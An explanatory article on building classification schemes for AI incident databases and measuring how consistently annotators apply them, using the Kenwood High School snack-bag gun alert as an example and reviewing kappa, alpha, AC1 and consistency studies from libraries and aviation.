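# How to design classification schemes for AI incident databases that annotators apply consistently

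## What is an AI incident database, and why does its classification matter?

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system played a part in harm or, in some databases, came close to causing it. The events range from car crashes and wrongful arrests to scams with cloned voices. Most of the evidence comes from the press, and some from court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures. These databases follow the example of older fields. Aviation authorities collect incident reports, and security engineers keep a shared catalogue of software flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) names that catalogue as an inspiration for the AI Incident Database (AIID), which aims to make incidents less likely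 to recur.

Someone has to sort the records before anyone can tell whether AI scams are becoming more common, or which kinds of system injure people most often. An annotator, either a person or a language model, reads each record and assigns labels for the harm, the cause, the kind of system and the setting. If two annotators would label the same record differently, any count of the labels depends partly on who assigned them. The design problem is to write categories and rules that keep such differences small without pushing annotators into wrong labels.

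### Incidents, hazards and near harm

The databases differ in what they collect. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an AI incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The definition includes "alleged" because the database's editors record what public sources report and do not rule on every factual claim. To decide whether an event implicates an AI system, an editor asks whether that particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the main cause.

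Near harm means that the system helped start a chain of events that could easily have ended in harm, but something outside the system stopped it. An example is a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. It usually wouldn't count as near harm if the robot detected its own fault and shut down, because the safeguard that stopped it was part of the system.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts an event as an incident only if it actually harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. A narrowly avoided collision can therefore be an incident in the AIID but at most a hazard for the OECD. The AIID's nearest term for a hazard is "issue", and Paeth and colleagues wrote in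 2024 that they planned to align the two. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes a third definition, from the AIAAIC repository, which also includes events that only potentially cause harm.

### The main databases

The AIID held 1,460 incidents in April 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). By then it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Human editors decide what becomes a record and tag who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed. The AIID also hosts several schemes for classifying its records, but Sidhu and colleagues report that none covers the whole database. In 2024 the two most prominent, one about harms and one about technical failures, covered 214 and 188 of more than 750 incidents.

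The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. Software gathers them from the news, and language models screen them for inclusion and assign the labels. The total includes events that could have caused harm as well as events that did, so it is not a count of harmful events alone.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. It accepts submissions from the public, and its editors curate the entries directly. The dataset behind *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) includes 1,478 AIAAIC entries.

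The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents into the seven domains and 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that researchers compiled from earlier frameworks. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses an export of 1,498 incidents, each with a domain and 30 severity ratings. Software assigns the domain labels. The AIID marks MIT categories as "Machine-Classified" where it displays them beside its own records.

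### The bag of chips at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He told The Banner, a local news outlet, that he had finished a bag of Doritos and put it in his pocket. A system made by Omnilert that searches images from the school system's cameras for guns flagged him. Police officers arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

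The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) fills in the middle:

- 7:04 p.m.: the system issued an alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: three safety officials reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: the first officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

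Maryland's Inspector General for Education later found that the principal had not noticed the cancellation. The Banner reported that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image, which on a phone could make a user overlook the second message. The inspector general also concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. Omnilert's spokesperson had cited the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way he held it. Investigators found no evidence of racial bias, but Allen's grandfather rejects that conclusion, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The grandfather said that Allen, who is Black, was in therapy a month later.

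### From event to published count

An event enters a database only if somebody reports it, and many harms go unreported. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), a report is a single source document, such as a news article. A contributor submits the report, and an editor attaches it to the existing record of the event or, if there is none, opens a new one. The record is the database's own account of the event, with a title, a date, a paragraph of about 500 characters and tags. The Kenwood case became *Incident 1250* in the AIID, based on three news reports. Its tags list Omnilert as the developer, the school system as the deployer, and Allen, students, minors and "educational communities" as harmed parties.

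The OECD creates its incident records without an editor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as it stood in 2025. The articles come from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common answer determines the event's status. Another model writes the title, summary and labels from three articles, chosen by the rank of their outlets. Finally, the software compares the new event with similar ones already in the monitor, and a model decides whether to merge them. The OECD's record of the Kenwood case, *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025), lists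 more than thirty articles.

The labels come from a classification scheme, which consists of facets, categories and rules. A facet is one independent question asked of every record, such as what harm occurred. A category is one of the permitted answers, such as "psychological". The codebook holds the written definitions, decision rules and examples that annotators follow. Anyone can then filter the records by category and publish a count, but that count can change without any change in the actual incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn that the AIID's totals for each company or group reflect current tagging practice and may change when editors clean up old records.

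### One event, several defensible labels

Two careful annotators could read everything about the Kenwood case and name different main harms without either making a mistake. One might choose loss of liberty, because police handcuffed a boy who had done nothing. The other might choose psychological harm, because he had guns pointed at him and ended up in therapy.

Published labels vary in the same way. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children and used this one as a worked example. Their scheme allows one harm to the individual, one harm to the wider population, and one primary failure. For the individual harm, they chose loss of rights and freedoms over physical harm because the boy suffered no bodily injury. That left no place to record his distress. The OECD's scheme permits several harm types, so both the loss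 of rights and the distress appear.

| Source of the labels | Harm or risk | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (MIT categories, by machine) | Lack of capability or robustness | AI; unintentional; after deployment |
| OECD (by machine) | Psychological; human or fundamental rights | No separate label; the written explanation blames a malfunction |
| Jiao and colleagues (by hand) | Loss of rights and freedoms; erosion of due process | General robustness and reliability failure |

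The MIT label in the first row names the kind of risk, not what happened to the student, so a reader who takes it for a harm type will miscount harms. Even within the OECD's record, the machine-written explanations attached to individual articles vary. One mentions harm to the community, another describes the physical restraint as harm, and a third states that the harm was distress, not physical injury.

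The cause is even harder to classify. All three rows give it as the software's recognition error. But safety officials caught that error within two minutes, and police came anyway because the principal acted on a cancelled alert. An annotator could reasonably call this a failure of communication, or of the procedure that sent the alert to so many people at once. Jiao and colleagues add a contributing cause, the lack of a human confirmation step before the armed response, but the official timeline shows that people did check and correctly found no weapon. Tsui and Sottile reported early on, in CNN's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, that safety officials had quickly determined there was no weapon. The AIID's short description leaves this out, so an annotator who read only that paragraph would not know that anyone had checked.

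Reliability is the degree to which independent annotators give the same labels, and validity is the degree to which those labels are correct. Two annotators who both wrote "no human check" would agree but both be wrong. The pair who split between liberty and distress would lower the reliability of the data even though each had named a real harm. The fault there is in the question, which allows only one answer when two are true.

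### What depends on the labels

The simplest product of an incident database is a count of incidents by type. In the MIT export, malicious actors account for 567 of the 1,498 incidents, failures and limitations of AI systems for 314, discrimination and toxicity for 243, misinformation for 196, and privacy and security for 112. Human-computer interaction accounts for 42, and socioeconomic and environmental harms for 24. Reclassifying relatively few records can change the small categories substantially. If annotators moved 21 records into human-computer interaction, it would grow by half.

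Journalists and governments use such counts to identify trends. TIME reported that incidents involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022. It also reported that misinformation and discrimination had declined in 2025, while human-computer interaction, the class that includes cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", had grown. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. The monitor is meant to inform policy, so a theme that shrinks only because annotators file its records under other themes could lose attention.

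Incident labels can also serve as evidence in arguments about regulation. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) asked whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI systems later cause. They collected 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, matching them by risk type. The companies disclosed the risk type of 67% of system failures but only 2% of social system harms, such as damage to the information ecosystem. The researchers conclude that the filings cover risks to companies but omit harms to the people affected, and suggest that public authorities could change this by holding companies to account.

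That finding depends on how finely the scheme divides risks. With the MIT repository's 24 subdomains, 98% of social system harms never appear in the filings, before or after the incident. With its seven broad domains, the figure drops to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counts as disclosure of harm to the information ecosystem. The figure for system failures is 33% either way, so the gap is much narrower with the broad domains but does not disappear.

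Labels for cause matter most to the people who have to fix the problem. Jiao and colleagues found that harm to children occurs most often alongside failures of deployment, governance and misuse, and they conclude that model testing alone cannot anticipate the most commonly documented harms. Their tally counts only the primary failure, so it records Kenwood as a robustness problem, even though they attribute its severity to the escalation procedure rather than to the error, which was ordinary. To improve that procedure, the inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. A developer who filters the data for robustness failures will find the case and see a reason to improve the detector, but a school official who filters for failures of procedure will miss it.

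## How is agreement between annotators measured?

Designers test a classification scheme by having two or more annotators label the same records separately, then comparing the labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of records on which the annotators chose the same label. If they agree on 85 of 100 records, raw agreement is 85%.

Raw agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare between facets, because annotators who guess also agree some of the time. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that chance agreement is more common when there are fewer categories or when records are spread unevenly among them. Two people who pick at random agree on half the records when there are two categories, but on only a third when there are three. Raw agreement on the MIT repository's seven domains would therefore tend to be higher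 than on its 24 subdomains, even if annotators understood both equally well. If one of two categories holds 95% of the records and two annotators assign labels at random in that proportion, they agree on 90.5% of records, so annotators who reached 90% agreement would have done slightly worse than guessing.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

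Kappa is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved, divided by the most they could have achieved. It is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. The agreement expected by chance is calculated by multiplying the two annotators' rates of use for each category and adding up the products.

In this invented example, two annotators answer two yes-or-no questions about the same 100 incidents: whether a malicious actor caused the harm, and whether anyone was physically injured.

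| | Malicious actor | Physical injury |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 2 |
| Only annotator A says yes | 10 | 8 |
| Only annotator B says yes | 5 | 7 |
| Both say no | 45 | 83 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 82.8% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.13 |

On malicious actors, A says yes to 50 records and B to 45. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes on 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of records and no on 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%, so they would agree on 50% by chance. They agree on 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

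On injuries, A says yes to 10 records and B to 9. By chance, both would say yes to 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.9% of records and no to 0.90 × 0.91 = 81.9%, so they would agree on 82.8%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828), or about 0.13.

### Why rare categories score low

The annotators disagreed on 15 records in each column. At least one of them marked an injury in 17 records, but both did in only two. At least one marked 55 records as malicious, and both marked 40. Almost all of the 85% agreement on injuries comes from records where neither annotator marked one. Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that kappa for a rare category is close to the share of one annotator's "yes" records that the other annotator also marked "yes". Here that share is about a fifth, and a small correction lowers it to a kappa of 0.13.

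Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, and people disagree about whether this is a defect. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) treats it as an artefact of prevalence (how common each category is), which doesn't necessarily mean that the coding was poor. One category usually dominates in security data, so this happens often. Artstein and Poesio accept that most labels in such data may well be correct, but they defend the low score because reliability means being able to tell categories apart. If most records should be labelled "no", an annotator who wrote "no" every time would also be right about most of them.

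For an incident database, the defence seems stronger the more people use the labels to find particular kinds of incident. Someone who filtered for injuries would get ten records from A's labels and nine from B's, but only two records would appear in both sets. Still, a reader can't tell from a low kappa alone whether the annotators were confused or the category was rare, so reports need to give the counts beside it.

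### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who both label every record. Databases often have more annotators than that, and not everyone labels everything. Fleiss' kappa, despite its name a relative of a slightly different coefficient, allows more annotators but requires the same number of labels for each record. Krippendorff's alpha has neither restriction. It came out of content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, and Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

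alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The calculation pairs up the labels that each record received. If two annotators label the main harm in the Kenwood case as loss of liberty and a third labels it as psychological harm, one of the three pairs agrees and two disagree. Combining the pairs from all records gives the observed disagreement. The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels in the study would differ. A record with only one label forms no pair and is excluded, but a record with two labels still counts when others have three or four.

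Alpha doesn't remove the prevalence problem. On the invented data it is 0.70 for malicious actors and 0.13 for injuries, the same as kappa to two decimal places. The calculations differ slightly because kappa uses each annotator's own rates and alpha pools them. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when the aim is to learn how well the written instructions would work for other annotators. That is the usual aim when one annotator labels most of a database's records and several label only a test sample. In practice the choice rarely matters much. In a study with 18 annotators, Artstein and Poesio found that the results with and without pooling matched to three decimal places.

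Alpha can also weight disagreements by size on an ordered scale, such as severity from 1 to 5. If the designer uses squared differences, a 2 against a 3 counts as one unit of disagreement and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. For unordered categories, every mismatch counts the same. Designers can set other distances, but this choice changes the alpha for the same labels, so they need to publish the distances they used.

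On a rating scale, alpha can be low because the records barely differ. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) includes ratings of machine-written explanations on a scale from 0 to 10. For coherence, the annotators' scores differed by only 0.46 points on average, and 92% of pairs were within one point, yet alpha was −0.043. Across all the qualities they rated, mean alpha was 0.157, while another coefficient, Gwet's AC2, averaged 0.764. The small gaps suggest that the annotators did not seriously disagree. But if nearly every explanation gets a similar score, the ratings do little to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

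### Gwet's AC1

AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales. The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to deal with the prevalence problem. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) objects that kappa calculates expected agreement as if annotators guessed on every record. Gwet instead assumes that they guess only on some records and know the right answer on the rest. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* similarly argues that when two experts both answer "no" most of the time because they correctly recognise that most cases are negative, kappa attributes their agreement to chance.

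AC1 keeps the shape of kappa's formula but replaces the expected agreement. With two categories, and p as the average share of "yes" labels, it becomes:

expected agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Gwet treats a guess as a coin toss, so when at least one annotator guesses, the two match half the time. Nobody can observe how often annotators guess, so he estimates it from how evenly they spread their labels, as 4 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of labels that are "yes". This estimate equals 1 when half the labels are "yes" and approaches 0 when nearly all of them are the same. Multiplying it by the one-half chance of a match gives the formula for chance agreement, 2 × p × (1 − p).

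For malicious actors, p is 0.475 and AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa. For injuries, p is 0.095, expected agreement falls to 0.172, and AC1 is 0.82. The injury question now scores higher than the malicious-actor question, even though the annotators agreed on only two injuries out of 17.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2 × p × (1 − p) is how often two annotators would *disagree* if each independently applied the category at rate p. For a given level of raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as a category becomes rarer, while kappa falls. In their example, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of cases and overlap as little as those rates permit. They agree on 80% of cases, and kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. In the invented injury data, if A and B had marked injuries at random, at rates of 10% and 9%, their AC1 would be about 0.79, only slightly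 below the 0.82 they got by reading the records.

Gwet also argued that AC1 is less biased than its competitors. Vach and Gerke reply that he measured bias against a "true" value taken from his own model of guessing, which favored AC1. The dispute depends on whether a lopsided set of labels is good evidence that annotators seldom guessed. It may be when the common answer is obvious, but it is weak evidence when an annotator can reach that answer by overlooking something, such as an injury mentioned in the last paragraph of a news article. AC1 can be useful alongside kappa or alpha, but it shouldn't replace them for rare harms.

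### Records with several labels

Kappa and alpha in their usual forms assume that each annotator assigns one label per facet. Some schemes allow several, as the OECD's does for harm types, so each annotator produces a list. Library researchers have long compared such lists with two measures. Hooper's measure, also called the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels across the two lists. Rolling's measure divides twice the number of shared labels by the combined length of the lists.

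Suppose one annotator labels an incident with physical harm, psychological harm, loss of liberty, rights violation and damage to reputation. Another chooses psychological harm, loss of liberty, rights violation and harm to the community. They share three of six distinct labels, so Hooper's measure gives 3/6 = 0.50. Rolling's measure doubles the number of shared labels and divides by the combined length of the two lists (5 + 4), which gives 6/9 = 0.67. Rolling's is higher whenever the lists overlap only partly, so a consistency figure means little without the name of the formula. In language technology, Rolling's formula is also called the Dice coefficient or pairwise F1. James (2026) describes it in *Counting on Consensus* as a way to compare the passages that two people mark in a text.

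Neither measure corrects for chance. If annotators attach "rights violation" to nearly every record, their lists will overlap even when they agree on nothing else. Both measures also treat related but different labels as complete disagreement. *Measuring inter-indexer consistency using a thesaurus* (Medelyan and Witten, 2006) criticizes earlier indexing studies for the same problem and proposes a measure that can take related meanings into account.

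A simple remedy for the chance problem is to treat each category as its own yes-or-no question and calculate kappa or alpha for each. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss' kappa to records with one or more categories and combines the results into one coefficient. It also recommends checking each category's contribution, because the combined coefficient can obscure a paradoxically low value. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers software for a version of alpha that accepts several labels per record.

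### What counts as good agreement?

The best-known scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| Below 0 | Poor |

They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them to help discuss one example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted the records of 218 patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. Their classifications give kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair" on the new scale.

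Researchers have since used the bands as pass marks. In *SoK*, Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of factors that affect the response to cybersecurity incidents and set a kappa of 0.61 as the minimum for acceptable quality. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) argues that the bands have no special authority in the evaluation of AI systems. The bands don't suit AC1 either, because AC1 tends to be higher than kappa for the same labels.

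Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. Under the usual rule, an alpha above 0.80 is good, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace the rule to a 1980 book by Krippendorff, and the linguist Jean Carletta introduced it to computational linguistics in 1996. They note that Krippendorff had proposed 0.67 very cautiously, and that by 2004 he considered even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". After reviewing a decade of practice, they describe choosing an adequate level of agreement as "little more than a black art".

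Other recommended thresholds vary just as much. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025) cites minimum kappas from 0.4 to 0.8 and favours the strict end where mistakes could cause substantial harm. Caban proposes an alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 where the result decides deployment or goes to a regulator. It makes sense to require higher agreement for labels that support official statistics than for labels that help a researcher find cases to read, but none of these thresholds is based on a calculation of how much harm a wrong label would do.

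A single threshold is also much harder to meet for rare categories. At the rates in the invented data, annotators can disagree about malicious actors in ten of every 100 records and still reach a kappa of 0.80, but they can disagree about injuries in only about three. Designers who apply the same threshold to every category will be tempted to drop or merge the rare ones, which may be the ones users most need.

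### What should a reliability report contain?

Many studies don't report even basic measures of agreement. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found no chance-corrected measure of agreement in 26 of them. He chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

A report on an incident scheme should give agreement for each facet and each category, with the number of records behind each figure. An average across facets can hide frequent disagreement about the cause, because annotators nearly always agree on the country. Broad and narrow levels of the same facet also need separate figures. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) had language models apply taxonomies of software engineering problems and found that alpha tended to fall at the more detailed levels. They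 also counted how many of the available labels the models used, because annotators who keep to a few labels can agree often without testing the rest of the scheme. The most useful addition is the full table of labels each annotator chose, so that readers can see which categories people confuse and calculate whatever coefficient they prefer.

Each figure needs a confidence interval, a range that shows how much it could vary from sample to sample. With 100 records, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.84 for the kappa of 0.70 on malicious actors. It runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect" and includes both of Krippendorff's thresholds. For injuries, the interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.39. For alpha, researchers usually use bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times and looking at how the result varies. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021)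 is free software that does this and also accepts missing labels.

The records should be a random sample of the database, because hand-picked examples may be unusually clear. But a random sample will contain few examples of rare categories. Human-computer interaction makes up under 3% of the MIT export, so a random sample of 100 records would include about three. Krippendorff recommends that every category occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. Taken literally, that requires about 500 records for a category that covers a tenth of the database, and about 6,400 for human-computer interaction, over four times as many as the export contains. A second sample with extra examples of the rare categories is a workable compromise. Its results should be reported separately, because changing how common a category is also changes kappa.

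Agreement must be calculated from the labels that annotators gave before they discussed them. Discussion and majority votes can improve the final labels, but those labels no longer show how often people would agree on their own. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) recounts an earlier study by Nehyba and Štefánik in which kappas between pairs of annotators were only 0.10 to 0.51. The researchers then kept the sentences on which most annotators agreed and had their two most consistent annotators settle the remaining disagreements. The final reported kappas were 0.35 to 0.67. A reader who saw only the final kappas would overestimate how well a new annotator would do with the same instructions, especially on the hard cases that the researchers had removed.

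The annotators should not be the people who wrote the scheme. Long-term collaborators may agree because they know what the project is for, even if the codebook is unclear. Krippendorff asks for at least three annotators, chosen by stated criteria, who work separately and follow instructions that stay the same throughout the test. The report should also include what the annotators read. Hjørland (2006), in *Consistency in Knowledge Organization*, warns that indexers who rely too much on titles tend to be consistent but wrong, and the AIID's short description of the Kenwood case could mislead annotators in the same way.

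## How consistently do trained people classify in libraries and in other safety fields?

*Inter-indexer consistency studies, 1954-1975* (Leonard, 1977) reviews two decades of library research on whether trained people give the same document the same labels. Indexers, like incident annotators, read a text and choose labels from a fixed vocabulary so that other people can find it. Safety fields have fewer such studies, but their categories, such as human error and severity, are closer to those of an AI incident database.

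### Documents that libraries indexed twice

Some of the best evidence comes from 60 records that PsycINFO, a database of psychology literature, accidentally processed twice between 1996 and 1998. The indexers had no reason to take special care, as they might have in an experiment. Leininger (2000), in *Interindexer consistency in PsychINFO*, compared the two sets of labels. Consistency on check tags, the routine labels that indexers consider for every document, was 66% by Hooper's measure and 77% by Rolling's. For subject terms, Leininger looked for one indexer's main terms anywhere in the other's list, and consistency was 49% by Hooper's measure.

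*Indexing consistency in MEDLINE* makes the same comparison for 760 articles that appeared twice in the medical database MEDLINE. Indexers again agreed most on check tags. They agreed more on an article's central concepts than on its peripheral points, and more on main headings alone than on main headings with subheadings. The article's length and language made no difference to consistency.

Agreement between institutions is often lower. Tonta (1991), in *A Study of Indexing Consistency*, compared the subject headings that the Library of Congress and the British Library had assigned to the same 82 titles from the same list. On average, 16% of the headings matched exactly, and 36% matched at least in part. Reich and Biever (1991), in *Indexing consistency*, found 24% consistency in one sample and 45% in another between two organisations that used the same thesaurus.

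These figures make indexers look less consistent than they are. Two indexers who each choose four terms and share three of them score only 60% by Hooper's measure. Indexers also choose from a large vocabulary, so they would rarely match by chance. Scoring 49% here may take more skill than reaching 85% raw agreement on a yes-or-no question.

### What raised or lowered consistency

A small vocabulary helps indexers classify consistently. *Indexing consistency in Information Science Abstracts* (Sievert and Andrews, 1991) studied a service whose indexers had to choose one main heading and one or two subheadings from a very short list. Consistency was highest for terms from the controlled list and lowest for terms that indexers could also take from ordinary language. But the labels matched completely almost half the time and not at all almost half the time. Sievert and Andrews suggest that the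 short list and the limit on terms may explain this split, since so few labels per document leave little room for partial agreement.

The evidence is mixed on whether assigning more terms lowers consistency. Sievert and Andrews found that it did. *Inter-indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales* (Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty, 2011) reports the opposite tendency from a small study of pictures, where consistency ranged from 10.8% to 48.0%. Differences in how many terms indexers assign may matter more than the number itself. Indexers in Wales averaged between 2.5 and 4.7 terms per picture. If one person assigns 2.5 terms and another 4.7, Hooper's measure can't exceed about 53%, even if the longer list contains every term in the shorter one. An incident scheme can avoid this problem by asking annotators a yes-or-no question about each harm instead of letting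 them list as many as they like.

Reich and Biever attribute the inconsistency they found partly to a very specific vocabulary. They also blame differences in policy, in the number of terms, and in which concepts indexers thought worth recording, none of which were resolved by sharing a thesaurus. Iivonen (1990), in *Interindexer consistency and the indexing environment*, also found low consistency across organisations, but the figure clearly depended on whether terms, concepts or broader aspects were compared, since two indexers can notice the same thing and name it differently.

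There is less direct evidence on training and tools in libraries. Svenonius and McGarry studied the headings of 100 books and concluded that headings can be assigned objectively, according to Hjørland's *Consistency in Knowledge Organization*. They recommended better cross-references between headings, more notes on what each heading covers, and more training for cataloguers. These suggestions are sensible, but the studies of accidental duplicates can't test them because nobody varied the training or the notes.

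### Cooper's argument against consistency as a goal

Cooper (1969) challenged many librarians' assumption that consistent indexing was a sign of good indexing. *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?* uses a counterexample to refute two hypotheses about how consistency and quality might be connected. Cooper concluded that consistency figures would indicate little about quality until somebody derived equations linking consistency to successful retrieval.

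Suppose that 20 of 100 incident records involve a physical injury, but only eight of the headlines mention it. One pair of annotators follows a bad rule, which is to judge harm from the headline. Another pair reads the whole article, and each of them misses two injuries, though not the same two.

| | Headline only | Whole article |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries each annotator finds | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
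| Raw agreement | 100% | 96% |
| Kappa | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The headline readers agree perfectly with each other but miss 12 injuries, so a designer who chose between the two rules by kappa alone would pick the worse one.

Indexing software applies the same rules to every article, so running it again would repeat its errors rather than reveal them. *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* examines automatic indexing errors involving *Malus*, the term for the apple genus, in PubMed, the public search service for MEDLINE. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* reports that 8% of the articles with that term were about something else called "apple", such as a brand or an acronym. In *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025) checked records that an algorithm had indexed in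 early 2023 and found that the algorithm often missed a main concept of the article.

People can also agree on the wrong label. *Goals and strategies* reports that 26.8% of articles indexed with the term "Overdiagnosis" were about a related idea, such as misdiagnosis or overtreatment. If every indexer confused these ideas in the same way, their agreement would be high. By contrast, human indexers missed only about 3% of randomised controlled trials, a common and well-defined type of study.

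Reliability is still useful despite Cooper's argument. When two annotators give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, so low agreement limits how accurate the labels can be. But annotators can agree on a wrong answer, so designers also need to check the labels against a reference sample. That check assumes a right answer exists, which Hjørland questions for subject indexing, where the best choice depends partly on the indexer's view and on what the service is for. An incident codebook can reduce this difficulty by stating the purpose of each facet, since a regulator and an engineer may want different information from a "cause" facet.

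### Aviation accidents

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which came out of military aviation, sorts the human causes of accidents into 19 categories across four tiers: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) reports the largest test described here. At the end of a two-day course, 125 safety professionals from several industries classified 95 statements, five for each category. Each statement described a cause from a real accident report.

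Average raw agreement was 84.8% on the four tiers and 68.7% on the 19 categories. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell, from 0.79 to 0.67, so chance explains only part of the drop. About half of the disagreements were between categories in the same tier, and merging the categories into tiers removed only those. When 59 of the participants repeated the exercise two weeks later, the results were almost identical.

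Agreement varied widely around this average, with an alpha of 0.82 for "physical environment" but only 0.56 for "skill-based error" and 0.46 for "decision error". The two error categories differ in whether the person was acting automatically or deliberately, which a written account may not make clear. *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents* found a similar spread in 523 accidents of the Republic of China (Taiwan) Air Force, with kappas from 0.44 to 0.83 across 18 categories.

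Some of Ergai's participants also labelled the consequence of an act instead of the act itself. One statement described a construction worker who smoked marijuana at work without his managers' knowledge. Half the participants chose "exceptional violation", the intended answer, but 31% chose a mental or physiological state, apparently because they were thinking about the drug's effects on him. A codebook can prevent this by specifying which step in the chain of events to label.

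Ergai's design made agreement easier than it would be in practice. She tested the statements on ten graduate students and rewrote the vague ones, and the participants did not have to find the causes in a report themselves. She reviews two studies of air traffic incidents in which agreement was much lower. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), Olsen trained the coders with a workbook instead of a course. Olsen and Shorrock gave 11 Australian military controllers two real incident reports and a more detailed version of HFACS.

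| Study | Broader level | Finer level |
|---|---|---|
| Ergai, 125 safety professionals | 84.8% (tiers) | 68.7% (categories) |
| Olsen, four air traffic controllers | 64.8% (tiers) | 36.1% (categories) |
| Olsen, three human factors specialists | 56.4% (tiers) | 34.5% (categories) |
| Olsen and Shorrock, 11 controllers | 39.9% (categories) | 19.8% (detailed codes) |

The studies differ in too many ways for us to isolate the effect of training or of reading whole reports. But agreement is lower at the finer level in every row. Specialists did no better than controllers, although both groups were very small.

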